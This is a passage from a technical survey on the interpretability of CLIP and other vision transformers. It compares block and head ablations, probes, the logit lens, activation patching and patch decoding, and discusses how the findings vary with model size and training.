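Skipping blocks in CLIP could reduce accuracy much more than the table suggests, because the table shows the losses from replacing blocks with fitted linear maps. A fitted map keeps whatever part of a block's output a linear function of the token's own vector can predict, including much of any constant part. In the 12-block version of DINOv2, skipping block 6 cut ImageNet accuracy from 74.5% to 28.8%, while replacing it with a linear map gave 73.0%, in both cases with a classifier trained after the change. Cannistraci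 and colleagues do not report results for skipping blocks in CLIP, and their table has no row for block 0.

Work on compressing CLIP provides little of this information. *ReplaceMe* (Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues, 2025) shortens the image encoder of CLIP L/14 by 13% and 25% without retraining. It removes a run of blocks whose input and output are most alike, and merges a linear correction into the MLP layer just before the gap. The method is designed to find blocks that can be removed with little loss in performance, so it doesn't measure how much each block contributes. *Prune Once* (2026) removes 60% of CLIP's individual weights and prunes early layers more heavily than deep ones, but removing some of a layer's weights is a much milder intervention than removing the whole layer.

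A plain skip of every CLIP block in turn, scored by zero-shot accuracy, seems to be missing from the literature, as does cumulative skipping from either end. The other models allow some guesses:

- Block 0 is probably not removable. It changes the vectors more than any other block in ViT-Base and DeiT-Base, with similarities of 0.63 and 0.59.
- The last block is probably the worst one to lose after that. In *TOAST*, DeiT models were most sensitive at the earliest blocks and DINOv2 models at the late ones, and CLIP's losses look more like DINOv2's.
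- A 12-block CLIP can probably spare one block somewhere between 2 and 5 and not many more. The 24- and 32-block versions may have more room.

The missing experiment would take little compute. If the residual streams are saved from an intact run, skipping block $l$ requires computing only the blocks after it. For a 12-block model, all 12 single skips together take $11+10+\dots+0=66$ block computations per image, or five and a half ordinary passes. A researcher could run the experiment three times, with zeros, means and linear maps as the replacement, and could skip the block separately at the class token and at the patches.

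### Heads whose removal helps

In the finest-grained removal study of a CLIP image encoder, *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) disabled each of the 144 attention heads of a ViT-B in turn. The model was Chinese-CLIP, a version trained on Chinese captions, and the task was to retrieve the image that matches a given caption. They measured mean recall, the average of the shares of captions whose image ranked in the top 1, top 5 and top 10.

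For each token, they multiplied the head's attention weights on the patches by 0.1 and rescaled all the weights to sum to one, rather than setting the head's output to zero. If a head gave 0.2 to the class token and 0.8 to the patches, the patches' share falls to 0.08 before rescaling and 0.29 after it, and the class token's share rises to 0.71. The head's output is then mostly a transformed copy of the class token. Later layers recompute from the changed input, so the result is a total effect that includes changes in those layers.

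| Head disabled | Mean recall |
|---|---|
| None | 79.9 |
| Block 11, head 6 | 81.1 |
| Block 10, head 7 | 80.8 |
| Block 10, head 9 | 80.8 |
| Block 3, head 11 | 77.2 |
| Block 8, head 2 | 76.6 |
| Block 11, head 1 | 76.2 |

Every block has at least one head whose removal slightly improves accuracy, and the five largest gains all come from blocks 9 to 11. The last block contains both the most harmful head and the most useful one. Direct-effect curves can understate the importance of early heads. For example, removing head 11 of block 3 lowers accuracy by 2.7 points, more than removing most heads in the last block, even though block 3 is far below the layers that directly produce the answer.

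Picking the best of 144 results on one set of about 1,000 images exaggerates the gains. To check this, Lin and colleagues simultaneously disabled all the heads whose individual removal had improved results. Mean recall rose by 2.6 points on the images used for the selection and by 1.5 points on a separate test set, so a good part of the improvement is real.

Retrieval also differs from classification in what it ranks, so a head that hurts retrieval may be neutral for classification. Zero-shot classification ranks classes for a fixed image, so a head that makes an image slightly more similar to every text does no harm. Retrieval ranks images for a fixed caption, so the same head could move some images up every ranking.

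Lin and colleagues tested classification with a group of heads chosen for that task. They chose the heads with an automatic search over combinations, guided partly by 500 ImageNet training images with template captions. This raised zero-shot accuracy from 68.12% to 69.17% for the B-sized OpenCLIP model, from 72.62% to 74.11% for L, and from 76.17% to 77.28% for H. In the retrieval version, the search chose 31% to 40% of the heads. For the English models, these were mostly in the early and late blocks.

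Whether a head is harmful depends on the images. On a harder retrieval benchmark, disabling the chosen heads raised the average score on natural photographs from 74.8 to 77.4, but lowered the score on pictures of code, calculations and Chinese text from 17.1 to 14.6. The search for harmful heads used everyday photographs, and it discarded some heads that help with other kinds of images.

### A layer that can go may still be in use

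A layer may contribute to the model's output even if the model performs well without it, because other layers may compensate for its removal, as C did in the toy example. Removing the four lowest-scoring blocks of DINOv2-Giant lowers accuracy by 0.07 points, but going from 12 removed blocks to 16 lowers it by 16 points. The four extra blocks have similarities of 0.972 to 0.976, close to the 0.98 of the blocks removed first. Either the blocks had been compensating for one another, or the remaining ones could no longer handle the altered input.

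Removing layers together as well as separately gives a rough test. If $\Delta$ is the accuracy lost, the interaction between two layers $A$ and $B$ is

$$I(A,B)=\Delta(A\text{ and }B)-\Delta(A)-\Delta(B).$$

A positive value means that removing both layers lowers accuracy by more than the sum of the two single drops. The same comparison works for three layers. In *TOAST*, skipping block 21 of a 24-block ViT-L lowers ImageNet accuracy by 1.55 points, skipping block 22 by 1.31 and skipping block 23 by 0.23. These drops add up to 3.09 points, but skipping all three blocks lowers accuracy by 4.10, so single removals understate their combined contribution.

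Computing $I$ on accuracy can produce such an interaction even when no layer compensates for the loss of another. Suppose an image's margin is 0.05 and each of two layers contributes 0.03 to it. Removing either layer leaves a margin of 0.02, so the answer is still correct, but removing both leaves −0.01, which is an error. Computing $I$ on margins removes this artefact. The single losses are 0.03 each and the joint loss is 0.06, so the interaction is zero. If a later layer had made up for part of each single loss, the interaction on margins would be positive.

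The effect of removing layers depends on the test images as well as the measure. With a new classifier trained for CIFAR-100, the same ViT-L scored 86.61% without blocks 21 to 23 and 86.32% with them. Results on CIFAR-100 alone would have suggested that the three blocks were redundant, but removing them lowered ImageNet accuracy by four points.

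## Checking ablation results against what each layer contains

The drop in accuracy from removing a layer shows how much the model relies on that layer, but not what the layer's output contains. To find that out, researchers leave the model intact and try to predict the class from its intermediate states. Even if a classifier can read the class from the output of block 6, the later blocks may do more than pass it along, because a model may carry class information that it never uses. A model may also depend on states from which no simple classifier can read the answer.

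### Linear probes and the logit lens

The usual place to look is the class token. Let $x^{l}$ be its vector as it enters block $l$. A linear probe has new weights at every depth, which the researcher fits on labelled images:

$$\hat y_{\text{probe}}=\arg\max_c\,\big(w_c^{l}\cdot x^{l}+b_c^{l}\big).$$

The logit lens trains nothing. In CLIP it applies the final layer normalisation, the projection $P$ and a comparison with the text vector $t_c$ of each class:

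$$\hat y_{\text{lens}}=\arg\max_c\,\cos\big(P\,\mathrm{LN}(x^{l}),\,t_c\big).$$

The probe and the lens can disagree completely. Suppose the class token entering block 5 is $(1,0)$ for every cat and $(-1,0)$ for every dog, and the read-out uses only the second coordinate. A probe at block 5 separates the classes perfectly, while the lens gives cats and dogs the same score. If block 5 then moves the difference into the second coordinate, the lens separates them from block 6 on, although block 5 added no information.

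Something like this seems to happen in real models. In a ViT-B/16 trained on labelled images, *Lab Note* found a large gap between probes fitted at each layer and the model's own classifier applied to the same class tokens. The directions that encode the class apparently change with depth.

The lens is even less reliable in CLIP. Di Salvo, Rai and colleagues (2026) warn in *Vertical Fusion* that intermediate states of CLIP-style models give no meaningful zero-shot predictions, because training fits the projection only to the final layer. Removing blocks from the end of CLIP B/16, which quickly brought accuracy to zero in the ablations described earlier, is nearly the same operation as applying the lens. So if the lens fails at block 8, that doesn't show that class information is absent there.

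Training can also change the layer at which the lens first gives the correct class. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 classifier on 10,000 blurred or noisy ImageNet images at a time. On corrupted images, the correct class then ranked first at an earlier layer on average, especially for blur. This average covers only images that the lens classified correctly at some layer. That set may differ between the original and fine-tuned models, which could account for part of the shift.

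A probe's score means little without a baseline, and it can depend on the probe as well as on the layer. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) trained probes to estimate distances in photographs from the states of a 12-layer vision transformer. The best linear probe, at layer 8, had an average error of 0.875 metres, but a probe on the same network with random weights had an error of only about 1.07 metres. A nonlinear probe with 257 times as many parameters did worse than the linear one, probably because it overfitted.

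### Class information in the patch tokens

Vilas and colleagues gave an early layer-by-layer account of where class information develops in vision transformers. They applied the logit lens to every token of seven models, all trained to classify labelled images, and scored each token by its class identifiability:

$$r=1-\frac{k}{|C|},$$

where $k$ is the number of classes that score higher than the correct one and $|C|$ is the number of classes. A token scores 1 if the correct class ranks first. With 1,000 classes, a score of 0.95 means that 50 wrong classes rank higher.

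Identifiability therefore rises much earlier than accuracy. At layer 5 of the ViT-B/16 in *Lab Note*, the lens on the class token had about 10% accuracy but about 95% identifiability. A claim that the class "emerges" at some layer is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

In the seven models, mean identifiability increased over the blocks for both class and patch tokens. By the last block, the correct class ranked first for 52% to 90% of patch tokens, depending on the model. The model that classifies by averaging its patch tokens had the lowest percentage, but it was more accurate than the B/32 model in which the correct class ranked first for 61% of patch tokens. A model can evidently classify well even when its individual patch tokens are poor classifiers.

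Patches on the object developed class information earlier than patches on the background, but in the deeper blocks many background patches decoded to the object's class too. Vilas and colleagues tested in the B/32 whether each group needed the other:

| Patch tokens measured in the last block | All patches present | Other group removed from the input |
|---|---|---|
| On the object | 71.91% | 44.70% |
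| On the background | 56.24% | 38.68% |

The figures are the share of tokens for which the correct class ranks first. Background patches still reach 38.68% when the object is missing, so the model must partly recognise the class from its usual surroundings. Being able to read the class from a patch therefore doesn't show that the object was there.

To find which layers supply the predictions that end up in the residual stream, Vilas and colleagues also compared the class each layer's output favoured with the class the stream favoured afterwards. In the early blocks, the stream's top class usually matched neither the attention layer's nor the MLP layer's. The influence of the attention layers peaked in the last of the B/32's 12 blocks, and that of the MLP layers peaked one block earlier, in block 11 by the paper's numbering, which starts at 1. They explain that this is the last MLP layer whose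 output at the patch tokens can still reach the class token. The results for the model that averages its patch tokens fit this explanation, because that model's final MLP layer can affect the output through the patch tokens and had the largest influence of its MLP layers.

The second-order effects in CLIP B/32 follow a similar pattern and are largest for the MLP layers of blocks 8 to 10 (counting from 0, so block 10 is second-to-last). This agreement is useful because the two studies used different methods and differently trained models.

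Vilas and colleagues then tested whether probes identify the tokens that the model's decision depends on. They trained a probe for every token position and layer of the B/32, using ten images per class, and removed patches in the order of their probe scores. In some inner layers the probes were more accurate than the lens, yet their scores did not significantly predict which patches mattered to the decision. A ranking based on the lens did much better, and they could use it to remove up to 60% of the patches without lowering accuracy.

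That comparison wasn't quite equal, because the lens-based ranking also used gradients with respect to the attention weights, which carry information about what the class token reads. The probe scores didn't use these gradients, so the test is stronger evidence against choosing patches by probe score than for the lens in general.

### Shuffling class tokens between images

*Lab Note* compares what a probe can read from the class token with what the model needs from it. It covers five models: a ViT and a BEiT, both fine-tuned to classify; a DeiT; a DINOv2; and OpenAI's CLIP B/32. At each layer, the author trained a probe on the class token and also ran the shuffling test described earlier, which replaces each image's class token with another image's from that layer on.

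Probe accuracy rose gradually with depth in all five models, but shuffling did not reduce accuracy until the last layers. Shuffling is a demanding test because the later attention layers must supply enough new information from the patches to outweigh the evidence from the other image.

DINOv2 classifies from the average of the patch tokens as well as the class token, and DeiT uses a second learned token alongside the class token. The author reran these two with only the class token feeding the output. Every model except CLIP then fell to chance when the shuffle came at the last layer, which confirms that the intervention worked.

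The CLIP result doesn't carry over to zero-shot CLIP, because the model tested feeds the average of its final patch tokens to a newly trained linear classifier. As expected, shuffling the class token had little effect at any depth, which shows only that CLIP's patch tokens don't need it. The trained classifier was also fairly inaccurate, and a probe on the final class token did better.

Shuffling could be repeated on zero-shot CLIP by restoring the projection and the text vectors. In the direct-effect results for L/14, replacing the first 20 attention layers' contributions to the class token with constants reduces accuracy only slightly, which suggests that shuffling at those depths would also have little effect. But late heads also use the class token to compute their attention weights. Direct-effect ablation keeps those weights fixed and shuffling would change them, so shuffling could reduce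 accuracy even where the direct-effect curve is flat.

### Patching tokens in a counting model

Probes and interventions can also give conflicting results for patch tokens. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 classifier to count black shapes on a grid. Each shape filled whole patches, and the model counted 1 to 10 shapes with 100% accuracy on the test images.

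The experiment used activation patching, which copies a token's vector from one image's run into the same layer and position of another image's run. The later layers then recompute from the patched vector. For example, one image might contain objects A and B, and the other only A. The measure is the score for a count of "2" minus the score for a count of "1".

| Token copied between the runs | Where copying flips the answer | Where a probe reads the count |
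|---|---|---|
| Object B, or the empty patch in its place | Early layers | Not tested separately |
| Object A, present in both images | Middle layers | Above 90% only in the final layers |
| Class token | Final layers | Above 90% from the middle layers |

In the second row, copying A's token from the two-object run into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2, although the number of objects in the image hadn't changed. By the middle layers, A's token must therefore contain information about the rest of the image.

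The token does not contain the exact count. In a test with three objects, Huang and Chang copied the token of the one rectangle into a run on an image with only that rectangle. The answer rose from 1 to 2 at layers 7 and 8 (counted from 0) but never reached 3. With four objects, no combination they tried recovered the full count. They saw the same general pattern across 20 image pairs.

The class token shows the opposite mismatch. In the middle layers, a probe could read the count from it, but copying it changed nothing. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still writing to the class token at that depth, so later writes override the copied value. In the final layers, the object tokens no longer matter because attention has stopped carrying their information to the class token. They call this account preliminary.

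The low probe scores in the middle layers may be partly an artefact. Each probe had about 750 training images for vectors with 768 entries, so a linear classifier could fit the training set without finding a pattern that generalises. The interventions don't have this problem. But counting requires information from every object, whereas a few patches may be enough to recognise a cat, so the exact depths may not apply to classification.

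### Decoding patch tokens in CLIP

A common way to show where a vision transformer "sees" an object is to apply the lens to each patch token and colour the image by the score of the object's class. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, tested whether such maps can be trusted. For each image they averaged the class score over the patches on the object ($S_{\text{obj}}$) and over the background ($S_{\text{bg}}$), then measured

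$$\mathcal A=\frac{\text{number of images with } S_{\text{obj}}>S_{\text{bg}}}{\text{number of images}}.$$

They call a model aligned if $\mathcal A$ is at least 66.7%, inverted if below 33.3%, and unexplainable in between. For most classifiers and for CLIP, they decoded the patches after the second-to-last block, because training never affects the last block's patch outputs in these models.

| Model | $\mathcal A$ |
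|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 classifier | 98.4% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 92.2% |
| DINOv2 L/14 | 63.5% |
| ViT-B/16 trained with sharpness-aware minimisation | 6.4% |
| DeiT-S/16 | 1.4% |
| OpenAI's CLIP B/32, B/16 and L/14 | 2.3%, 2.0%, 4.3% |
| OpenCLIP L/14 and H/14, trained on LAION-2B | 2.8%, 2.9% |

Most classifiers trained on labelled images were aligned, but every contrastive image–text model was inverted. In CLIP, the patches on an elephant usually match "a photo of an elephant" less well than the patches around it do. Poor accuracy doesn't explain the inversion, because the inverted DeiT-S/16 classified 90.6% of the same images correctly. The inversion isn't specific to CLIP's softmax loss either, because a B/32 that Schaffer and colleagues trained with a class token and SigLIP's sigmoid loss was also inverted, at 22.5%.

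They also proved, for a toy transformer with one attention layer, that aligned, inverted and uninformative maps are all compatible with the same optimal predictions. This is possible because the matrix that determines what attention copies can change the scores. If the patch on a cat has a score of −0.3 for "cat" and the matrix reverses the sign, the class token receives +0.3. Training optimizes only the class token's score, so it does not favor either arrangement. In their small synthetic experiments, different random seeds sometimes produced different kinds of map from the same data.

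The toy model shows how CLIP's inversion can be compatible with the direct-effect heatmaps, which located objects fairly well in CLIP, but it doesn't establish why CLIP is inverted. Those heatmaps score each token after the head's value-output matrix has transformed it, while simple patch decoding skips that step. A CLIP study that needs a map should use the tokens' contributions through the heads, or check $\mathcal A$ first.

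Inverted maps also complicate claims about depth. A value of 2% means that the patches separate object from background in nearly every image, but with the opposite sign from the one expected. So a lens that finds the wrong class at the object's patches doesn't show that the patches lack information about the object. The pattern can also vary by class and layer within one model. In DINOv2 L/14, the maps for animals were inverted in the second-to-last block and unexplainable in the last, while those for other objects went from unexplainable to aligned.

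### The best layer depends on the task

The results so far are for predicting the main object's class or a count. Other targets are best predicted from different layers. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Use of Vision Transformers for AI-Generated Image Detection*, trained classifiers on the frozen states of CLIP L/14 to separate real photographs from generated ones, using every third layer from 3 to 24 (counting from 1). Middle layers generally beat the last one. Layer 12 was best for images from ADM, the generator that also supplied the training images, and layer 18 was best for images from BigGAN. Classifiers at different layers made mostly different mistakes, so the layers seem to contain partly different evidence.

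Telling real images from generated ones depends on local detail. Captions rarely mention that detail, so CLIP's training does little to preserve it in the final class token. Ablating the middle layers and measuring ImageNet accuracy would not show how useful those layers are for detecting generated images.

Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, also found that the best layer depends on the task, in a much larger, 50-layer contrastive model from Meta. They trained separate read-outs on its frozen layers. Answering questions about images worked best from layer 47, object detection and depth estimation from around layer 40, and tracking from around layer 30. Performance usually dropped sharply in the last layers, though less for tasks close to the contrastive training.

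The difference persisted when they fine-tuned the encoder together with a language model, connecting it at one of three layers:

| Layer connected | Questions about documents and charts | Captioning | Average over all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 65.5 | 112.8 | 76.9 |
| 47 | 65.9 | 115.7 | 78.1 |
| 50 (last) | 56.6 | 116.7 | 75.9 |

Captioning, which resembles CLIP's own training, benefits from the last layer, but performance on reading documents drops by about nine points there. Bolya and colleagues conclude that building the global image vector takes a substantial "decoder" at the end of the network, about six layers in their L/14. That is close to the four attention layers that dominate CLIP's direct effects, but the two numbers may not measure the same thing, because Bolya and colleagues inferred theirs from object detection, sampled only even layers, and used a model with an attention-pooling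 layer at the output.

Even for classification, the best layer depends on the images. Earlier studies disagreed about whether the last layer of a vision transformer is the best to probe. Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Layer by layer, module by module* that some of those studies tested only on ImageNet, which was part of the models' training data. They probed the class token of an 86-million-parameter ViT on 11 other datasets. The last layers did worse as the images differed more from the training data, for example because of added speckle noise. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on each dataset first, the last layer was best.

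A larger study, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026), tested 15 vision models, none of them CLIP, on 18 datasets, with probes inside the blocks as well as at their outputs. The best location was inside an MLP layer, just after its activation function, in 64.8% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset. The block's output, where most studies probe, was best in only 5.9%. The researchers picked each best location by its test score, so part of its advantage is luck, and they call the gains upper bounds for this reason. Still, a probe placed only at block outputs can miss much of what a layer computes.

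Earlier layers can lead to the right answer when the last layer leads to a wrong one. Di Salvo and colleagues trained a small neural network on the class token at each of the 12 depths of a DINOv2 B model. On ImageNet, the network at the last depth misclassified 10,971 of 50,000 images, and at least one network at an earlier depth was right on 18% of those. The share reached 76% on handwritten digits, but with few classes, 11 extra guesses will often include the right answer by chance. The ImageNet figure is more informative, but it doesn't show how to tell which layer is right for a given image.

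A depth therefore means little without the method and the question behind it:

| Method | Question it answers | Depth indicated |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-ablation of direct effects | Which layers write the class into the final class token? | Last four attention layers in CLIP L/14 |
| Linear probe on the class token | Where can a new classifier read the class? | Gradual rise from the early layers |
| Logit lens on the class token | Where does the model's own read-out give the class? | Later than the probe in a ViT-B/16 classifier; unreliable at earlier layers of CLIP |
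| Class-token shuffling | From what depth does the output need what the class token already holds? | Last layers in four models; not tested with CLIP's own read-out |
| Patching object tokens | Where does the answer still depend on the patches? | Early and middle layers in the counting model |
| Patching the class token | Where has the class token settled the answer? | Final layers in the counting model |
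| Decoding patch tokens | Do the object's patches match the class name? | Increasingly with depth in a ViT-B/16 classifier; inverted near the end of CLIP |
| Probes for other tasks | Where is the information for this task easiest to read? | Middle layers for generated images in CLIP L/14; layers 30 to 47 of 50 in Perception Encoder |

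## Comparing models of different size and training

The models discussed so far have between 12 and 50 blocks, and a finding about one may not hold for another. The best check for CLIP comes from Gandelsman and colleagues, who ran the same direct-effect ablations on models with 12, 24 and 32 blocks. They report that the last four attention layers account for most of the direct effect at all three sizes. Counted from the end, the location of these layers stays the same as models grow, but they make up a third of the smallest model and an eighth of the largest.

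### The same ablations at three sizes

All three models learned from the same dataset, LAION-2B. These are their zero-shot accuracies on ImageNet, in per cent:

| Terms replaced with their means | B/16 | L/14 | H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.22 | 75.25 | 77.95 |
| All MLP terms | 67.04 | 74.12 | 76.30 |
| What the class token passes to itself in the attention layers | 69.37 | 74.38 | 76.89 |
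| Both | 67.32 | 73.87 | 76.29 |

Replacing the MLP terms lowers accuracy by 3.18 points in B/16, 1.13 in L/14 and 1.65 in H/14, so the drop does not shrink steadily with model size. L/14 and H/14 are the cleaner comparison because they have the same patch size, and the drop is greater in H/14, the larger model.

The rise is probably too large to be due to chance in the choice of test images. If the ablation changes whether the model is right on 5% of the 50,000 images, the standard error of each loss is about 0.1 points, and the two losses differ by 0.5. But the comparison includes only one trained model of each size. A second L/14, trained from a different random start, might lose 1.5 points, in which case the difference could not be attributed to size.

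The drop in accuracy may also overstate the effect of ablation in B/16. A less accurate model probably has more images with small margins, so the same change in scores flips more of its predictions. Measuring margins would show whether the MLP terms contribute more in the small model or whether its predictions are just easier to flip.

In the last row, replacing both sets of terms gives higher accuracy than replacing the MLP terms alone in B/16, and nearly the same accuracy in H/14. At every size, the accuracy loss from replacing both is smaller than the sum of the losses from replacing each separately (2.90 against 4.03 points in B/16). Self-repair can't be the reason, because later layers don't recompute their outputs here. The two ablations may cause errors on many of the same borderline images, or the terms may partly oppose each other.

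Gandelsman and colleagues describe the attention-layer curves for all three models together, with a steep fall only over the last four layers, and give no values. For L/14, accuracy was still 72.77% with only the last four layers' heads, which shows that the early terms account for little. There is no such figure for B/16 or H/14, so one can compare roughly where the three curves bend, but not how much accuracy each model has lost before the bend.

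### Four layers or a share of the depth

The same four layers look quite different in different units:

| Last four attention layers | B/16 | L/14 | H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 8–11 | 20–23 | 28–31 |
| Share of all blocks | 33% | 17% | 12.5% |
| Heads | 48 of 144 | 64 of 384 | 64 of 512 |
| Share of the blocks' weights | 11% | 6% | 4% |

The last row follows from the architecture. In a model whose tokens have $w$ entries, an attention layer has about $4w^2$ weights and an MLP layer about $8w^2$, so four attention layers contain about $16w^2$ of the $12Lw^2$ weights in $L$ blocks.

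If the stage that writes the class into the class token has the same number of layers in every model, a larger model's extra blocks all come before it, in the early and middle layers. B/16 has 8 blocks before that stage, L/14 has 20 and H/14 has 28. Someone who wants to label the heads of a 48-block CLIP should then start at block 44.

If each stage takes up the same share of depth in every model, larger models have proportionally more blocks in each stage. The last third of the layers would then matter in every model, which means the last 8 attention layers in L/14 and the last 10 or 11 in H/14. Labelling only the heads in the last four layers would miss half of the relevant heads in L/14 and more than half in H/14.

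The direct effects fit a constant number much better than a constant third. But "the last four" is a reading of three curves, without a stated threshold, and it could easily be off by a layer. A threshold makes the comparison sharper. Let $A(d)$ be the accuracy when all attention terms except those of the last $d$ layers are constants, and let

$$d_{95}=\min\{d: A(d)\ge 0.95\,A(L)\}.$$

For L/14, the 72.77% is 96.7% of the intact accuracy, and that test ablated the MLP terms as well, so $d_{95}$ is probably at most 4. Now suppose that $d_{95}$ grows as a power of the number of blocks, $d_{95}\propto L^{\beta}$. A constant number of layers means $\beta=0$ and a constant share means $\beta=1$. If the true values were 3 in B/16 and 5 in H/14, both within one layer of the reported four, then

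$$\beta=\frac{\ln(5/3)}{\ln(32/12)}\approx 0.52,$$

which is about halfway between the two. The published description rules out a constant third but not slow growth.

Other results give slightly different counts. In their paper on neurons, Gandelsman and colleagues report that the largest direct effects in OpenAI's B/32 come from three attention layers, in blocks 9 to 11. Bolya and colleagues put the final "decoder" stage of their L/14 at about six layers, though with a different method and output stage.

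The choice of unit matters most for claims about early and middle layers. Block 5 is almost halfway through a 12-block model but only a sixth of the way through a 32-block one. Odonnat and colleagues avoid this problem by giving positions as percentages. Their position $p$ refers to layer $\lfloor \tfrac{p}{100}(L-1)\rfloor$, counted from 0, so 60% means block 6 of 12, block 13 of 24 or block 18 of 32. Percentages make results from different models easy to plot together, but using them assumes that blocks at the same relative depth correspond across models. They are also coarse for a 12-block model, where neighbouring blocks are 9 percentage points apart.

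Direct effects are near zero in the middle of the network at every model size, so they can't show whether the pattern there scales with depth or spans a fixed number of layers. The pattern of total effects could scale in proportion to depth even if the final stage has a fixed number of layers.

### Second-order effects in B/32 and L/14

The second-order ablation also detects the contributions of earlier layers, because it measures the effect an MLP layer has through later attention layers. The largest loss was smaller in L/14 than in B/32, where ablating block 9 lowered accuracy by about 33 points, and the losses in L/14 were spread over more blocks. In both models, the MLP layers with large second-order effects come just before the attention layers with large direct effects.

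We would expect a smaller maximum from a deeper model even if nothing else changed. Suppose the MLP layers in one quarter of the depth supply the whole signal, in equal parts. That quarter is three blocks in B/32 and six in L/14, so removing one layer takes away a third of the signal in the small model and a sixth in the large one. If the signal adds 0.12 to an image's margin and the total margin is 0.03, losing a third of the signal (0.04) changes the prediction, while losing a sixth (0.02) doesn't. Removing one layer at a time therefore makes deeper models look more robust. Removing the same share of the depth from each model would be fairer.

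The second-order effect may also miss more in a deeper model. A route from a neuron to the output can pass through or skip each later layer, so block 9 of B/32, which has four layers after it, has $2^4=16$ possible routes. The second-order effect includes only the two that pass through a single attention layer and nothing else. Block 19 of L/14, at about the same relative depth, has eight layers after it and 256 routes, of which the second-order effect includes four. Most of the long routes probably have little influence, but L/14 has far more of them to leave out.

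The two experiments also differ in several ways besides depth:

| | B/32 | L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | OpenAI's private set | LAION |
| Patch tokens | 49 | 256 |
| Neurons per MLP layer | 3,072 | 4,096 |
| Test images | 50,000 | 5,000 |

The smaller test set is the least serious of these problems. With 5,000 images, the standard error at 75% accuracy is about 0.6 points. An error of that size could obscure small losses, and so change how many layers seem to matter, but it couldn't hide a loss of 30 points.

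Training data and patch size are harder to rule out as causes. More patches give the late heads more places to read the same information from, which could in itself make the model less sensitive to one MLP layer. Running the ablation on both sizes from both sources could separate some of these causes, since OpenAI also released an L/14 and OpenCLIP has a B/32 trained on LAION-2B. The main constraint is computing time, since L/14 took five days on one GPU.

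### Removing heads at three sizes

Larger models have more heads, so more of them might be dispensable. Lin and colleagues searched for harmful heads in OpenCLIP models of sizes B, L and H. For the retrieval task, their search switched off 31% of the heads in B, 34% in L and 40% in H.

But the larger models benefited less. Mean recall for finding the COCO image that fits a caption rose by 2.6 points in B (from 58.9 to 61.5), by 2.4 in L and by 1.9 in H. Some of that decline is natural, because a better model has fewer errors left to fix. Still, the larger models had a larger share of their heads removed and gained less, which suggests that many of the extra removals did nothing.

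The search method makes this plausible. It is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of on/off settings for all the heads and repeatedly combines and alters the best ones. It ran for at most 100 generations at each model size, with a population of 48 settings for the 144 heads of B and 128 settings for the 512 heads of H. A head that makes no difference ends up on or off more or less by chance, so a model with more such heads can have a larger share of its heads removed without having more harmful heads.

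The Waterbirds test, in which Gandelsman and colleagues ablated the heads that respond to places, doesn't show a trend with size either. These are the accuracies on the worst group, in per cent:

| | B/16 | L/14 | H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 45.6 | 47.7 | 37.2 |
| Ten random heads ablated, best of five draws | 52.3 | 57.7 | 37.0 |
| Location heads ablated | 57.5 | 72.9 | 43.3 |

H/14 is the best of the three models on ImageNet but the worst here, both before and after the ablation. If the random control draws its ten heads from the whole network, it gets weaker as the model gets deeper. On average, 3.3 of the ten fall in the last four blocks of B/16, but only 1.7 in L/14 and 1.25 in H/14, and most heads in earlier blocks have almost no direct effect.

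The large gain in L/14 may be due as much to the choice of heads as to the model. Balasubramanian and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy in a CLIP B/16 from 50.7% to 74.4%, more than the hand-picked heads achieved in either B/16 or L/14. They chose ten components automatically, using a score for how strongly each responds to location rather than to birds. Their version of the dataset left out backgrounds that already contained birds, so the numbers are not strictly comparable.

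Even the accuracies of the intact models differ between studies. Lin and colleagues report 72.62% for L and 76.17% for H on ImageNet, compared with the 75.25% and 77.95% above, probably because the studies used different text templates. These gaps are larger than the loss from replacing all the MLP terms in the same models, so a size comparison that takes one model from each study would be unreliable.

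### Training matters as much as size

Balasubramanian and colleagues ablated direct contributions from the last layer backwards in six models, replacing each with its mean:

| Model | Training | ImageNet accuracy as the last layers go |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/16 | Captions, LAION-2B | Falls to zero within a few layers |
| DINOv2 B/14 | 142 million images without labels | Falls to zero within a few layers |
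| DINO B/16 | ImageNet without labels | Declines gradually |
| DeiT B/16 | ImageNet with labels | Declines gradually |
| Swin Base | ImageNet with labels | Declines gradually |
| MaxViT Small | ImageNet with labels | Declines gradually, with almost no loss over the last four layers |

The first four are plain vision transformers with 12 blocks and 768 entries per token, so size can't explain why two collapse and two don't. The two groups differ in whether the model was trained on ImageNet, the dataset that also supplies the test images. Labels don't explain the split, because DINO was trained without them and behaves like DeiT. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that training on ImageNet makes a model store features useful for that task redundantly across layers.

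The read-out is another possible explanation. CLIP compares the image with text vectors, whereas the other models have classifiers fitted to labelled ImageNet images, and such a classifier can learn to use whatever the earlier layers provide. But DINOv2 also has a fitted classifier and still collapses, so the read-out can't fully explain the difference. Repeating the ablation on images outside the training data of all six models would show whether the redundancy is general or specific to ImageNet.

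Balasubramanian and colleagues also remark that larger models with more layers, such as MaxViT, are much more redundant, but the evidence for an effect of size is weak.

MaxViT Small has more layers than a Base-size vision transformer but fewer parameters, about 69 million compared with 86 million. Balasubramanian and colleagues get 65 components from the last 10 layers of a 12-head model, which works out only if five of the layers are attention layers (60 heads) and five are MLP layers. By that count, the "last four layers" of MaxViT are two attention layers and two MLP layers. CLIP's last four attention layers, with the MLP layers between and after them, would count as eight.

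MaxViT also has more layers, with 22 pairs of attention and MLP layers as well as convolutional blocks. Removing four layers takes away less than a tenth of its total, compared with a sixth of the 24 attention and MLP layers in a 12-block model. Some of MaxViT's apparent extra redundancy may come from removing the same number of layers from each model instead of the same share.

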